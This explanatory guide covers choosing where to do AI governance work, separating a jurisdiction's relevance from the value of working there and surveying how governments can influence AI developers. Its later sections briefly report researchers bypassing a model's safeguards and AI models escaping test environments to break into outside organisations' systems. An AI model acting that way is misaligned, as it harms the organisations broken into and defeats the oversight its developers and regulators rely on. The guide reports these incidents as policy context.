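# How to choose where to do AI governance work

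## What AI governance work is and where it is done

AI governance is the set of laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Those involved include parliaments that pass AI laws, regulators who enforce them, committees that write technical standards and company boards that decide who may approve a new model. Definitions vary with their writers' interests. The EA Forum's *AI governance* entry describes the field as the study of norms, policies and institutions that could help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. (The EA Forum is the online discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.) 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people with similar aims, emphasised decisions in a review written around 2023. It expected national governments and the organisations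 that develop AI to matter most, with some international organisations and perhaps subnational governments mattering less.

AI governance work is paid or voluntary work to shape how AI is governed. Someone who wants to do it has to choose both a job and a place, which could be Washington, a US state capital, Brussels, London, Beijing, a smaller country, or the seat of an international body. The two choices constrain each other because some kinds of work must be done in one place, while others can be done almost anywhere.

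### The kinds of work, and what ties them to a place

The 2023 review divided the field into government work, policy research, jobs inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. Company jobs and auditing are mostly located where the AI companies are. The choice of jurisdiction matters more for government work, advocacy and policy research, and for funding the other kinds of work, which the review did not list.

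Government posts are the most firmly established. In July, the European Commission (2026), the executive of the European Union (EU), opened a call for staff to join its AI Office, and it expects about 40 openings over 2027. It wants technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, so the openings equal roughly a quarter of that number. Over 40 of the current staff work in the AI safety unit, which enforces the part of the act on general-purpose AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office*.

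A legal officer in that unit can apply the AI Act to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever its head office is, but has no authority over American export rules. Entry requirements also limit where someone can work. For an earlier round of AI Office posts, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024) listed citizenship of an EU member state, a degree, and knowledge of two EU languages. Most US federal posts require American citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. State governments can be somewhat less restrictive. A listing on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* offered a fellowship at the California Department of Technology, running from May 2026 to June 2027, to advise on frontier AI safety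 and contribute to reports for the legislature. Applicants needed the right to work full-time in the United States and had to work from within California.

Advocacy organisations try to influence officials from outside government. The Secure AI Project, an American nonprofit, campaigns at state and federal level for policies such as enforceable safety protocols for the companies that build the most advanced models. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* describes the usual methods, which are meeting policymakers to press a case and getting voters to phone their senators. Advocacy has no citizenship requirement, but it is nearly as local as government work, because legislators have most reason to listen to people who can vote for them, and their staff rely on people they already know and trust. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone trying to enter a new area of Washington policy may need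 20 or 30 informal coffee meetings, and the contacts do not transfer well. It recommends state-level work as training for federal jobs, but adds that a network built in one state may be of little use outside it.

Policy research done at think tanks can reach the people who make government decisions. In 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, began to study export controls on AI technology, along with data protection and cybersecurity. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, as AI development sped up, CSET researchers testified to Congress on how useful hardware export controls might be, the press cited their reports, and the centre's founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. This doesn't show how much the reports influenced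 policy, and the guide says it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made any difference to a policy. It also passes on a warning from several experts that much research on AI governance may prove useless.

Researchers in London can analyse export controls for readers in Washington, and some employers offer a choice of location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, advertised a three-month fellowship on the *Opportunities Board* that could be done remotely, in Washington or in London. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), another research organisation, offered a research fellow's post in either city. Location still matters somewhat. The CSET researchers worked near Congress, and 80,000 Hours says that the most effective think tanks build trust with officials, so that an idea reaches the right person at the right moment.

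Money is easier to move between countries than anything else this work needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports work on AI risk among other causes, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and so pays for much of the advice that leads people to these jobs. A donor can support work in a country without moving there or being a citizen, but the people who receive the grant need the access, contacts and legal standing that the donor lacks. Many countries also restrict foreign money in elections and lobbying.

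### The kinds of place

A jurisdiction is a body with legal authority over a territory or market. The main kinds differ in what the law lets them do.

- **National governments** can pass binding laws for their territory, control exports, fund research and sign treaties. They often split these powers. In the United States only Congress can make national laws, while a bureau of the Commerce Department controls which advanced AI chips companies may sell abroad.
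- **US states** can regulate business within their borders, as California and New York have done with developers of advanced AI, but Congress can often override them.
- **The European Union** can adopt regulations that apply directly in all its member countries, within the powers that its treaties grant.
- **Middle powers**, countries with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China, have the same legal authority at home as any other national government.
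- **International bodies** such as the United Nations can host negotiations and publish standards, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states have to carry it out.

A government's legal authority over AI can exceed its practical reach, and the middle powers are the clearest example. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, puts Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore in this group. Their parliaments are as free to legislate as any, but the companies with most power over AI are largely foreign, and these governments tend to prefer international agreement and non-binding guidance. The EU's legal authority for the AI Act comes from the treaty article that lets it harmonise national laws for the sake of its internal market, so it regulates AI largely as a product that crosses borders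 within that market.

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in the United States. China has strong developers whose best models are some months behind the leading US models.

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that American companies built every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, then probably the best model with freely downloadable weights, to be about level with an American model from December 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at three to six months, possibly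 widening to nine. An October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), found a smaller gap, with the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on one benchmark. But a small difference in test scores need not mean a short delay, and only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay from December 2026, Qian reads the past year's evaluations as consistent on the Chinese lag, and thinks that American fears of losing the race come more from anxiety than from the measurements.

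### The terms for comparing places

An example from outside AI makes the vocabulary easier to remember. A retired engineer wants fewer cyclists hurt on the local roads and has one free evening a week. The county council runs the main roads, and the village council runs a few lanes.

*Relevance* is how much a jurisdiction's decisions can change how AI develops or affects the world, regardless of who works there. Most cycling accidents happen on the county's roads, so the county is more relevant to them whether or not the engineer attends a meeting.

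*Tractability* is how much extra effort changes what a jurisdiction decides or carries out. If the county fixed its road plan last year and will not reopen it for five years, an evening of lobbying there changes very little. *Neglectedness* is how little of the same kind of work people are already doing in a place. If thirty cyclists attend every county meeting and nobody lobbies the village council, the village council is more neglected.

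*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the engineer persuades the village to put in a crossing. If the village had already ordered one, the engineer's impact is zero, however good the crossing is. If a neighbour would have made the same case a year later, the impact is one extra year of a safer road. People find this term the hardest to apply to themselves, because they can see the crossing but not what the neighbour would have done.

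*Personal fit* is how well a person is likely to do in a particular role. An engineer who reads plans well but dreads public speaking will probably do more good checking junction designs than addressing meetings. *Career capital* means the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that raise what a person can do later. A year on the county's roads panel may teach the engineer how schemes get funded and who really decides, even if it doesn't change any junctions. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the day answering phones, but can still gain knowledge and contacts that help a career more than a post with AI in its title would.

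All of these except relevance depend on the person, the project or the moment. Together with relevance, they determine the *value of work* in a place, which is the expected good that one more person, project or grant does there compared with what would happen otherwise.

### Who has written on the choice

Career advisers have written the most direct guidance, and 80,000 Hours has written the largest share of it. Its guide to American institutions advises readers to build career capital, work backwards from the issues they think most important, look for institutions with real power, prepare for sudden political opportunities and consider personal fit. The guide also names particular offices, committees and states, which 80,000 Hours describes as its best guesses. Most of that advice assumes readers will work in the United States and helps them choose where. Contributors to the EA Forum have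 discussed the wider question of which jurisdiction to choose, notably in a 2022 debate about the EU.

These writers are not independent of one another. 80,000 Hours publishes on the EA Forum as well as on its own site, and its funder also supports work on AI risk. They also share a main concern, that AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people use it to do harm on a vast scale or because it escapes human control. The aims in the 2023 review include keeping dangerous systems from release, reducing the risk of an arms race between countries or companies, and slowing development if it outpaces safety. When several of these writers agree that a place matters, their agreement partly reflects this shared concern.

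Policy scholars compare what governments do and seldom tell anyone where to work. CERRE lists six objectives that every jurisdiction it studied pursues in some mixture: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, industrial policy, managing AI's effects on the economy and society, and national security together with independence from foreign suppliers. Preventing harm covers a range from ordinary product safety to catastrophic risk.

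Readers with a different concern from that list can ask the same questions about a place, but should expect different answers. For someone who wants to stop employers from using biased hiring software, for instance, the law where the employers are matters more than where frontier developers have their offices. A state labour department or a national equality regulator may therefore be more relevant than any body that oversees the developers. Tractability, neglectedness and the rest apply to that department or regulator just as they do to the AI Office in Brussels.

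## Separating a place's importance from the value of working there

A place's relevance to AI governance is separate from the value of what one person or project can do there. The clearest statement of this difference came out of a disagreement on the EA Forum in early 2022. A post there asked whether the European Union was relevant to the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The author retitled it *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* after a commenter convinced them that most of the post answered that question instead. MichaelA's (2022) reading list, *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'*, gives the author's name only as Nicolas.

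### The exchange on the EA Forum

Nicolas collected eleven arguments in favour of the EU and eight against, without trying to weigh them. Nicolas also stated a view that the EU was relevant on balance, and disagreed with three of the arguments. People had already made career and funding decisions based on such arguments, so it mattered exactly what the arguments supported.

Twelve of the nineteen arguments got a full entry, and each full entry had a part on how the argument affected the EU's relevance. In some entries, that part was about something else. One argument was that people who worry about AGI should work on EU law now, while the EU is writing it, to build political capital (credibility, contacts and expertise) that they can use later. On relevance, Nicolas wrote that missing this chance would make it harder for them to influence the arrival of AGI. That may well be true, but it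 is about those people's prospects, not about what EU law can do to AI.

The commenter noticed this and suggested a title about whether people should work in the EU, since that was the question readers had to decide. Nicolas was not persuaded at first, replying that the post described considerations without prescribing anything, and that the value of EU work depended on the EU's relevance anyway. The commenter agreed with both points but distinguished between (a) how much EU policy affects the course of AI and (b) how worthwhile it is for someone to work in EU policymaking. The commenter wrote that an argument about (a) is by extension an argument about (b), but the reverse need not hold. For example, EU policy matters for animal welfare. This could be a reason to take a job in Brussels, because the job would keep open the option of working on animal welfare, but it is not evidence about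 whether EU policy will influence AI.

Nicolas thanked the commenter, changed the title and the introduction, and left the rest of the text as it was.

Michael Aird, who compiled the reading list, made a similar separation in the same year. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (Aird, 2022) lists several ways EU law could affect AI inside and outside Europe. Aird noted other reasons for *working* on EU law, such as gaining career capital or doing background research that is useful elsewhere, but also thought that the EU was probably already getting enough attention from people in AI governance. Someone can consistently think that a place matters in many ways and doubt that more people should go there.

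### Sorting the arguments

We can separate most of the arguments by imagining that nobody who reads the post could ever work in Brussels, lobby there or fund anyone who does. Arguments about the EU's relevance would be just as strong, because EU decisions would affect AI as much as before, but arguments that bear only on the value of work there would no longer matter. The last column of the table is for arguments that count only if something else is true.

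| Argument | Bears on relevance | Bears only on the value of work | Depends on an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brussels Effect carries EU rules abroad | Yes, in favour | | |
| The EU has few leading AI developers | Yes, against | | |
| The EU has very little influence on military AI projects | Yes, against | | |
| EU rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones | Yes, in favour, though Nicolas listed it as an argument against | | |
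| EU consumers and EU law favour safety | | | Counts only if the EU is relevant |
| Work on EU law builds political capital | | | Counts if the EU is relevant, or if the capital is useful elsewhere |
| People have limited influence from inside AI companies | | Yes, in favour | |
| EU citizens have the best personal fit for EU jobs | | Yes, in favour | |
| EU jobs build career capital | | Yes, in favour | |
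| Very few people do this work (neglectedness) | | Yes, in favour | |
| EU jobs also help other causes, such as animal welfare | | Yes, in favour | |
| Extra effort may achieve more in the US and China | | Yes, against | |

The commenter discussed all of these except the two on missing developers and military projects, which the same test puts under relevance.

The most familiar argument against choosing the EU is that it lacks leading AI developers. *Argument Against Impact* (2022), a post on this argument by the forum account EU AI Governance, named eleven EU projects aiming at AGI. The two with known funding had about €30 million and €41 million, which was minor next to OpenAI and DeepMind. Europe's position has not improved much since. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe lagged on key measures of competitiveness and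 had only limited leverage in the AI value chain, the sequence of inputs and companies that produces AI.

The argument bears mainly on one source of the EU's relevance, its authority over developers at home. The Brussels Effect depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe or foreign governments wanting to copy its laws, so it could work without a single European developer. Whether it still works for AI is unsettled, and Mok (2025) takes up the question in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* Mok still counts the EU, along with the United States and China, as one of three powers leading digital governance. So a reader can accept everything in *Argument Against Impact* about European companies and still think the EU is relevant. The post itself allows that there may be other pathways to impact.

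The argument about slowing American developers is on the wrong side of Nicolas's list. The argument is that American AI companies earn more in the EU than Chinese ones do, so European safety rules would delay the Americans more. That would make a Chinese developer more likely to build AGI first and, if AGI turns out to be easy to control, to be able to use it as they like. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would put it to worse use. Several of these steps are disputable, but anyone who accepts them has to believe that EU law could change which country builds AGI first, and few powers over AI would be greater than that. As the commenter said, this is an argument for the EU's relevance, and also for working there, since somebody in Brussels might prevent the harmful rule. Nicolas later commented that a more constructive version of the post would have listed factors instead of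 arguments for and against.

The claim that the EU is friendly to safety raises a different difficulty. Nicolas gave three reasons for it: European consumers demand trustworthy products, the EU treaties contain the precautionary principle, and a bloc that is behind in AI has an incentive to slow the leaders down with strict rules. The commenter accepted that this would magnify the EU's importance, but only if the EU had influence on AI to begin with. Even if it does, the effect of its friendliness on the value of working there is unclear. Friendly officials may be easier to persuade, but they may also pass good rules without any persuasion, in which case an extra advocate adds little.

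Political capital built in the EU can be used there if the EU is relevant. Otherwise it has to be useful elsewhere, and the commenter thought claims that it would be were "overstated at best". Another reader was more hopeful and described a halo effect, in which colleagues who see an official as an AI expert also trust that official on other technologies. Nicolas agreed about the halo effect but replied that regional knowledge and networks do not transfer. Someone building prestige in the EU could have spent the same years building it in the United States or China, along with useful contacts there.

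How neglected a place is affects the value of working there. In 2022, the equivalent of about five full-time members of the effective altruism movement worked on EU AI governance. Nicolas listed this as a reason for working there, because the next person could be unusually valuable, and as a reason against, because so small a group could offer few stable jobs and no established network. Neither argument bears on how much the EU can influence AI.

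Two further entries in the post are not in the table because each mixes the two questions and has to be split before anyone can use it. The first was that the EU was deciding on its AI law at that moment. This concerns relevance, because the legal definitions might shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years, and also the value of work, because people could still influence the drafts. The second was that EU legislation would not affect AGI enough to justify the effort of influencing it. A reader could agree with this because they think the effect is small, or only because they think the effort required is large.

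### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, 80,000 Hours among them, have a standard way of splitting up the value of extra work. They ask how much good an additional person (or an additional pound) would do on a problem, and write the answer as a product of three factors:

- **Importance** = good done ÷ per cent of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = per cent of the problem solved ÷ per cent increase in people working on it
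- **Neglectedness** = per cent increase in people working on it ÷ extra person

When we multiply the three factors, "per cent of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second. "Per cent increase in people" cancels between the second and third in the same way. This leaves good done ÷ extra person, the quantity we want.

The third factor depends on how many people already work on a problem. One more person adds 20 per cent to a group of five, but only half a per cent to a group of 200. If the other two factors are equal, the extra person does forty times as much good in the smaller group. They are seldom equal, however, and a problem may have attracted only five people because others looked at it and decided that nothing could be done.

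The factorisation was designed for comparing problems, such as malaria and pandemics, and needs some care when used to compare places. In the factorisation, "importance" means the good that would come from solving a problem. For a place, the problem has to be something like "this government may handle AI badly", and importance then corresponds to relevance. In ordinary speech, though, people call a place important for any reason that makes it attractive, including the jobs it offers.

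Using the three factors also means treating one extra person as much like another, so there is no separate factor for personal fit. And if a place's importance is zero, the product is zero, however much someone might learn or do for animals there.

### A formula for keeping the parts apart

The following formula has a separate entry for each of these things. It is a bookkeeping device for the comparison of places and does not come from the literature:

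**V = Σ P(s) · R(s) · Δ(s) + C**

- **V** is the value of work in a jurisdiction for a particular person, project or grant.
- **s** is a scenario, one of the ways in which AI might develop, and **P(s)** is the probability of that scenario. The sign Σ means that one works out the product for each scenario and adds the results.
- **R(s)** is the gain if the jurisdiction acts well rather than badly in that scenario. It includes effects abroad, so the Brussels Effect is part of R.
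- **Δ(s)** is the change that the worker makes to the probability of the jurisdiction's acting well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Tractability, neglectedness, access and personal fit all affect V mainly through Δ.
- **C** is the value of the work that does not pass through the jurisdiction's AI policy. It includes skills that the worker later uses elsewhere, research that helps people in other countries, and good done for other causes.

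The units are consistent because P and Δ are probabilities or changes in them, which have no unit, and R, C and V are all amounts of good. The formula also matches the older factorisation in the simplest case, where there is a single scenario and C is zero. If solving one per cent of the problem means making good action by the jurisdiction one percentage point more likely, then importance is R ÷ 100 and tractability times neglectedness is 100 × Δ, so their product is R × Δ.

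R and Δ need a value for each scenario because a place can matter a great deal in one future and hardly at all in another. A second commenter on Nicolas's post doubted that the EU could ever act fast enough in an AGI crisis. Nicolas drafted another argument for this doubt: 27 member states keep a large say in decisions, the EU-level budget is about 1.5 per cent of GDP against roughly 20 per cent in the United States, and the EU has no equivalent of an American executive order. But he thought this would matter mainly if AGI called for a strong, one-off intervention within three to six months. Over a longer period, legislation would count for more, and the EU had been more productive at legislating than a deadlocked Congress. In *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (2022), the forum writer MathiasKB suggested that the first developer of transformative AI might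 gain so much that giving up the European market would be worthwhile. The EU would then lose much of the leverage it normally gets from access to its market, and R would be smaller.

The formula makes at least two simplifications. It treats conduct as either good or bad, though the quality of real laws varies by degree, and it treats the probabilities of the scenarios as fixed, though a very influential worker might change those too. Neither simplification matters much for sorting arguments.

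The commenter's claim that every argument for relevance is also an argument for the value of work holds only in scenarios where P(s) and Δ(s) are both above zero. An argument for relevance is a reason to think that R(s) is higher in some scenario than one had supposed. Raising R(s) by one unit changes V by P(s) × Δ(s). For someone who cannot affect the jurisdiction's decisions in that scenario, Δ(s) is zero, so V doesn't change. Δ(s) can also be negative, for example if a clumsy campaign turns legislators against a sensible rule. V then falls as R(s) rises, because the campaigner is damaging something that matters more.

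The commenter could fairly reply that they were making a claim about arguments in general, and that they had said value also depends on other variables. Someone who has no idea of their own Δ might reasonably expect it to be slightly positive, and for that person, learning that a place is more relevant is encouraging. But the companies a government regulates can also see the evidence that it has power over AI, and they hire lobbyists accordingly. Whatever raises R may therefore lower Δ, so V could rise or fall.

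R measures the gap between acting well and acting badly, so it can also be large for a jurisdiction whose main influence is the harm it could do. Suppose a government can do nothing to make AI safer but could start a dangerous race by spending heavily on a careless national project. Its R is large, and somebody who makes the project less likely does a great deal of good. *European Union AI Development and Governance Partnerships* (2022), another post from the EU AI Governance account, applied this reasoning to Europe's agreements with other countries. If industry lobbying made the EU's approach bad for safety, it would be useful to stop that approach from spreading. Failing to act can also be harmful. A reviewer of Aird's piece suggested that without a united EU position, governments with good policies might lack a sufficiently influential ally.

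Work in an irrelevant jurisdiction can still have value, because if R is zero in every scenario, the sum is zero and V = C. A reader of *Argument Against Impact* made essentially this case for Brussels, writing that AI policy there might not be the most effective cause, but that there seemed to be more entry-level jobs than elsewhere, and a few years in one could prepare people to do more in the United States or China later. People who want to help animals also weigh up EU jobs without reference to AI. One such debate, which is entirely about C, appears in the comments on *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble*. There, an organiser of a programme on EU policy careers disputed the claim that a random job at a recommended animal charity does more good than a random job as an assistant in the European Parliament. The organiser argued that many charity workers are easy to replace,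 so their impact is only the difference between their skills and those of the next-best candidate.

A positive C is not enough to justify a move, though, because other places have a C too. As in Nicolas's reply about prestige, someone considering Brussels has to compare years there with the same years somewhere else.

### Two errors

People who confuse the two questions tend to make one of two mistakes. The first is to go where the power is without being able to affect it. For example, a Belgian economist might read that most frontier developers are American and move to Washington. R is as high there as anywhere, but the economist lacks the citizenship for most federal posts and knows nobody in Congress, and the think tanks may have many applicants with better contacts. Δ is then close to zero, so even a large R does not help much. Donors can make the same mistake by paying for another campaign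 on a famous bill after the legislators have made up their minds.

The opposite error is to call a place important because one can work there. Suppose that the economist stays in Belgium and applies to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It was hiring an EU policy analyst when Nicolas's post appeared, and a comment below the post invited readers to apply if they found the arguments in favour stronger. The economist's citizenship, languages and contacts all suit the job. These are good reasons to take it, and they raise Δ and C, but they don't change R. If the economist now tells people that the EU is crucial to the future of AI, that claim is based on the economist's fit for the job.

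This can mislead other people who reuse the claim, even if the economist happened to choose the right job. If the EU is relevant, it is relevant for everyone, so a donor in London or a law student in Ohio may reasonably act on the claim. But neither has the economist's passport, languages or friends in Brussels, so advice that was right for the economist may be quite wrong for them.

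## How a jurisdiction can affect AI development

A jurisdiction is relevant to AI only if its decisions influence the people who build AI, which can happen in six main ways. A government can use its legal authority over developers on its territory, control the chips and data centres that developers need, set conditions for selling in its market, pass laws that other governments copy, try out policies that others learn from, or take part in international negotiations. Each of these depends on someone else responding, and fails when they have a good reason not to.

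### Authority over developers at home

A government can order a company on its territory to test a model, report accidents or delay a release, and the company has to obey or go to court. This is the most direct route because no foreign company or government has to cooperate. It fails if officials know too little to give a sensible order, if a court or a later government reverses the order, or if someone abroad builds the same model anyway.

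The US federal government has authority over most of the leading AI developers. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to act and needed no vote in Congress. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could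 lead to more substantial federal oversight.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau used a binding power instead, directing Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, the directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

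The order was an unpublished letter that required export licences for the models and reportedly relied on controls meant for military-intelligence uses, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos 5 stayed available only to approved American organisations. The commerce secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

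The administration also pressured OpenAI that month, and the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted partners, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This limited release lasted two weeks, so the government delayed a wider release before its voluntary framework existed. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thought the companies had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still unpublished in October. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share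 them with foreign governments.

These events are strong evidence that federal officials can take a leading model off the market within hours. It is much less certain that they can make models safer this way. Developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the Atlantic Council points out that a later administration can undo executive measures as easily as this one took them. The Council wants Congress to write the criteria into law. Several bills before Congress in August would do part of this, including one that would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

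Some US states have passed laws that regulate large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

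Most leading American developers have their head offices in California, which gives its legislature authority over them. The influence of New York and Illinois depends more on developers wanting to do business there. Federal action could limit all three states' AI laws. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) notes that a December 2025 executive order aimed to limit conflicting state AI rules. Congress could also override the state laws entirely.

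China's government has at least as much control over its own developers. CERRE describes Chinese AI companies as effectively subordinate to the state's aims, and thinks US federal policy has moved closer to this model. Beijing also enforces the world's most extensive rules on AI-generated content, according to Haggard and McKinney. But many of the best Chinese models have open weights, which means anyone can download the model's trained parameters. Once someone has a copy, they can remove its safety training, and neither the developer nor the government can recall it. Haggard and McKinney think decisions in Washington and Beijing about whether developers may publish weights will affect the course of AI more than any statute.

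Britain has some direct authority too, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London. But its parent company is American and could move work elsewhere if British rules became too burdensome.

### Chips, equipment and data centres

Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make these chips or the equipment for producing them. A government with authority over one of those companies can refuse it permission to export. The company then has to respond, and in turn so do the developers who wanted the chips.

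The supply chain for AI chips runs through several countries. American companies design most of the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Korean firms produce the vast majority of the high-bandwidth memory that frontier training needs, and Japanese firms dominate the supply of silicon wafers and inspection equipment, according to Haggard and McKinney.

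The United States has used this route the most, mainly to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Buyers can get around such controls by smuggling chips, renting computers in a third country, developing their own chips or training more efficiently. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier, though they might have caught up without the controls. A chip ban does little for safety directly, because it affects who can train a large model but not how carefully they do it.

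Haggard and McKinney argue that standards set at such chokepoints have influence far beyond the countries that set them. This is plausible for technical standards in memory or wafers. To influence AI safety this way, the South Korean government would have to make the supply of memory depend on how buyers test their models, and Haggard and McKinney give no example of either Korea or Japan doing this. If it did, Korean manufacturers would lose sales and the United States could retaliate.

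A country that hosts data centres can attach conditions to building permits, electricity and inspections. The developer's easiest response is to build elsewhere, so this works best where power, land and chips are scarce. Governments can also order a data centre to stop running a model, but if the weights are public, someone can run the same model on other computers. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

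### Conditions for entering a market

A government with few developers of its own can still set conditions for selling to its residents. A foreign company can then meet the conditions everywhere, make a separate version for that market, or stay out. The first response is called the de facto Brussels Effect. The EU's AI Act is the main attempt to influence frontier developers through such conditions.

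Under the EU's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological attacks, hacking and loss of control over the AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions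 and use these powers where discussion is not enough.

Many companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but it still has to obey the act and show by other means that it does.

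The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post from the following weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* quotes.

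In some of its requests, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined its informal discussions. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale.

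The Commission soon had a harder case. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in early October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), and sent more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

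On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research activities and the models were in testing when they escaped. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the act's reach in October. If the exemption covers such tests, EU law will be weakest during testing, when developers know the least about what a new model can do.

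### Whether frontier models meet the conditions for a Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels Effect in 2012, set out five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and the willingness to regulate strictly. Its rules must apply to inelastic targets, meaning people or products that can't escape the rules by moving elsewhere. A company's conduct or product must also be non-divisible, meaning that following one standard worldwide is easier or cheaper than following several. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article on the AI Act, lists competition policy, environmental standards and data protection among the areas where Bradford found the effect.

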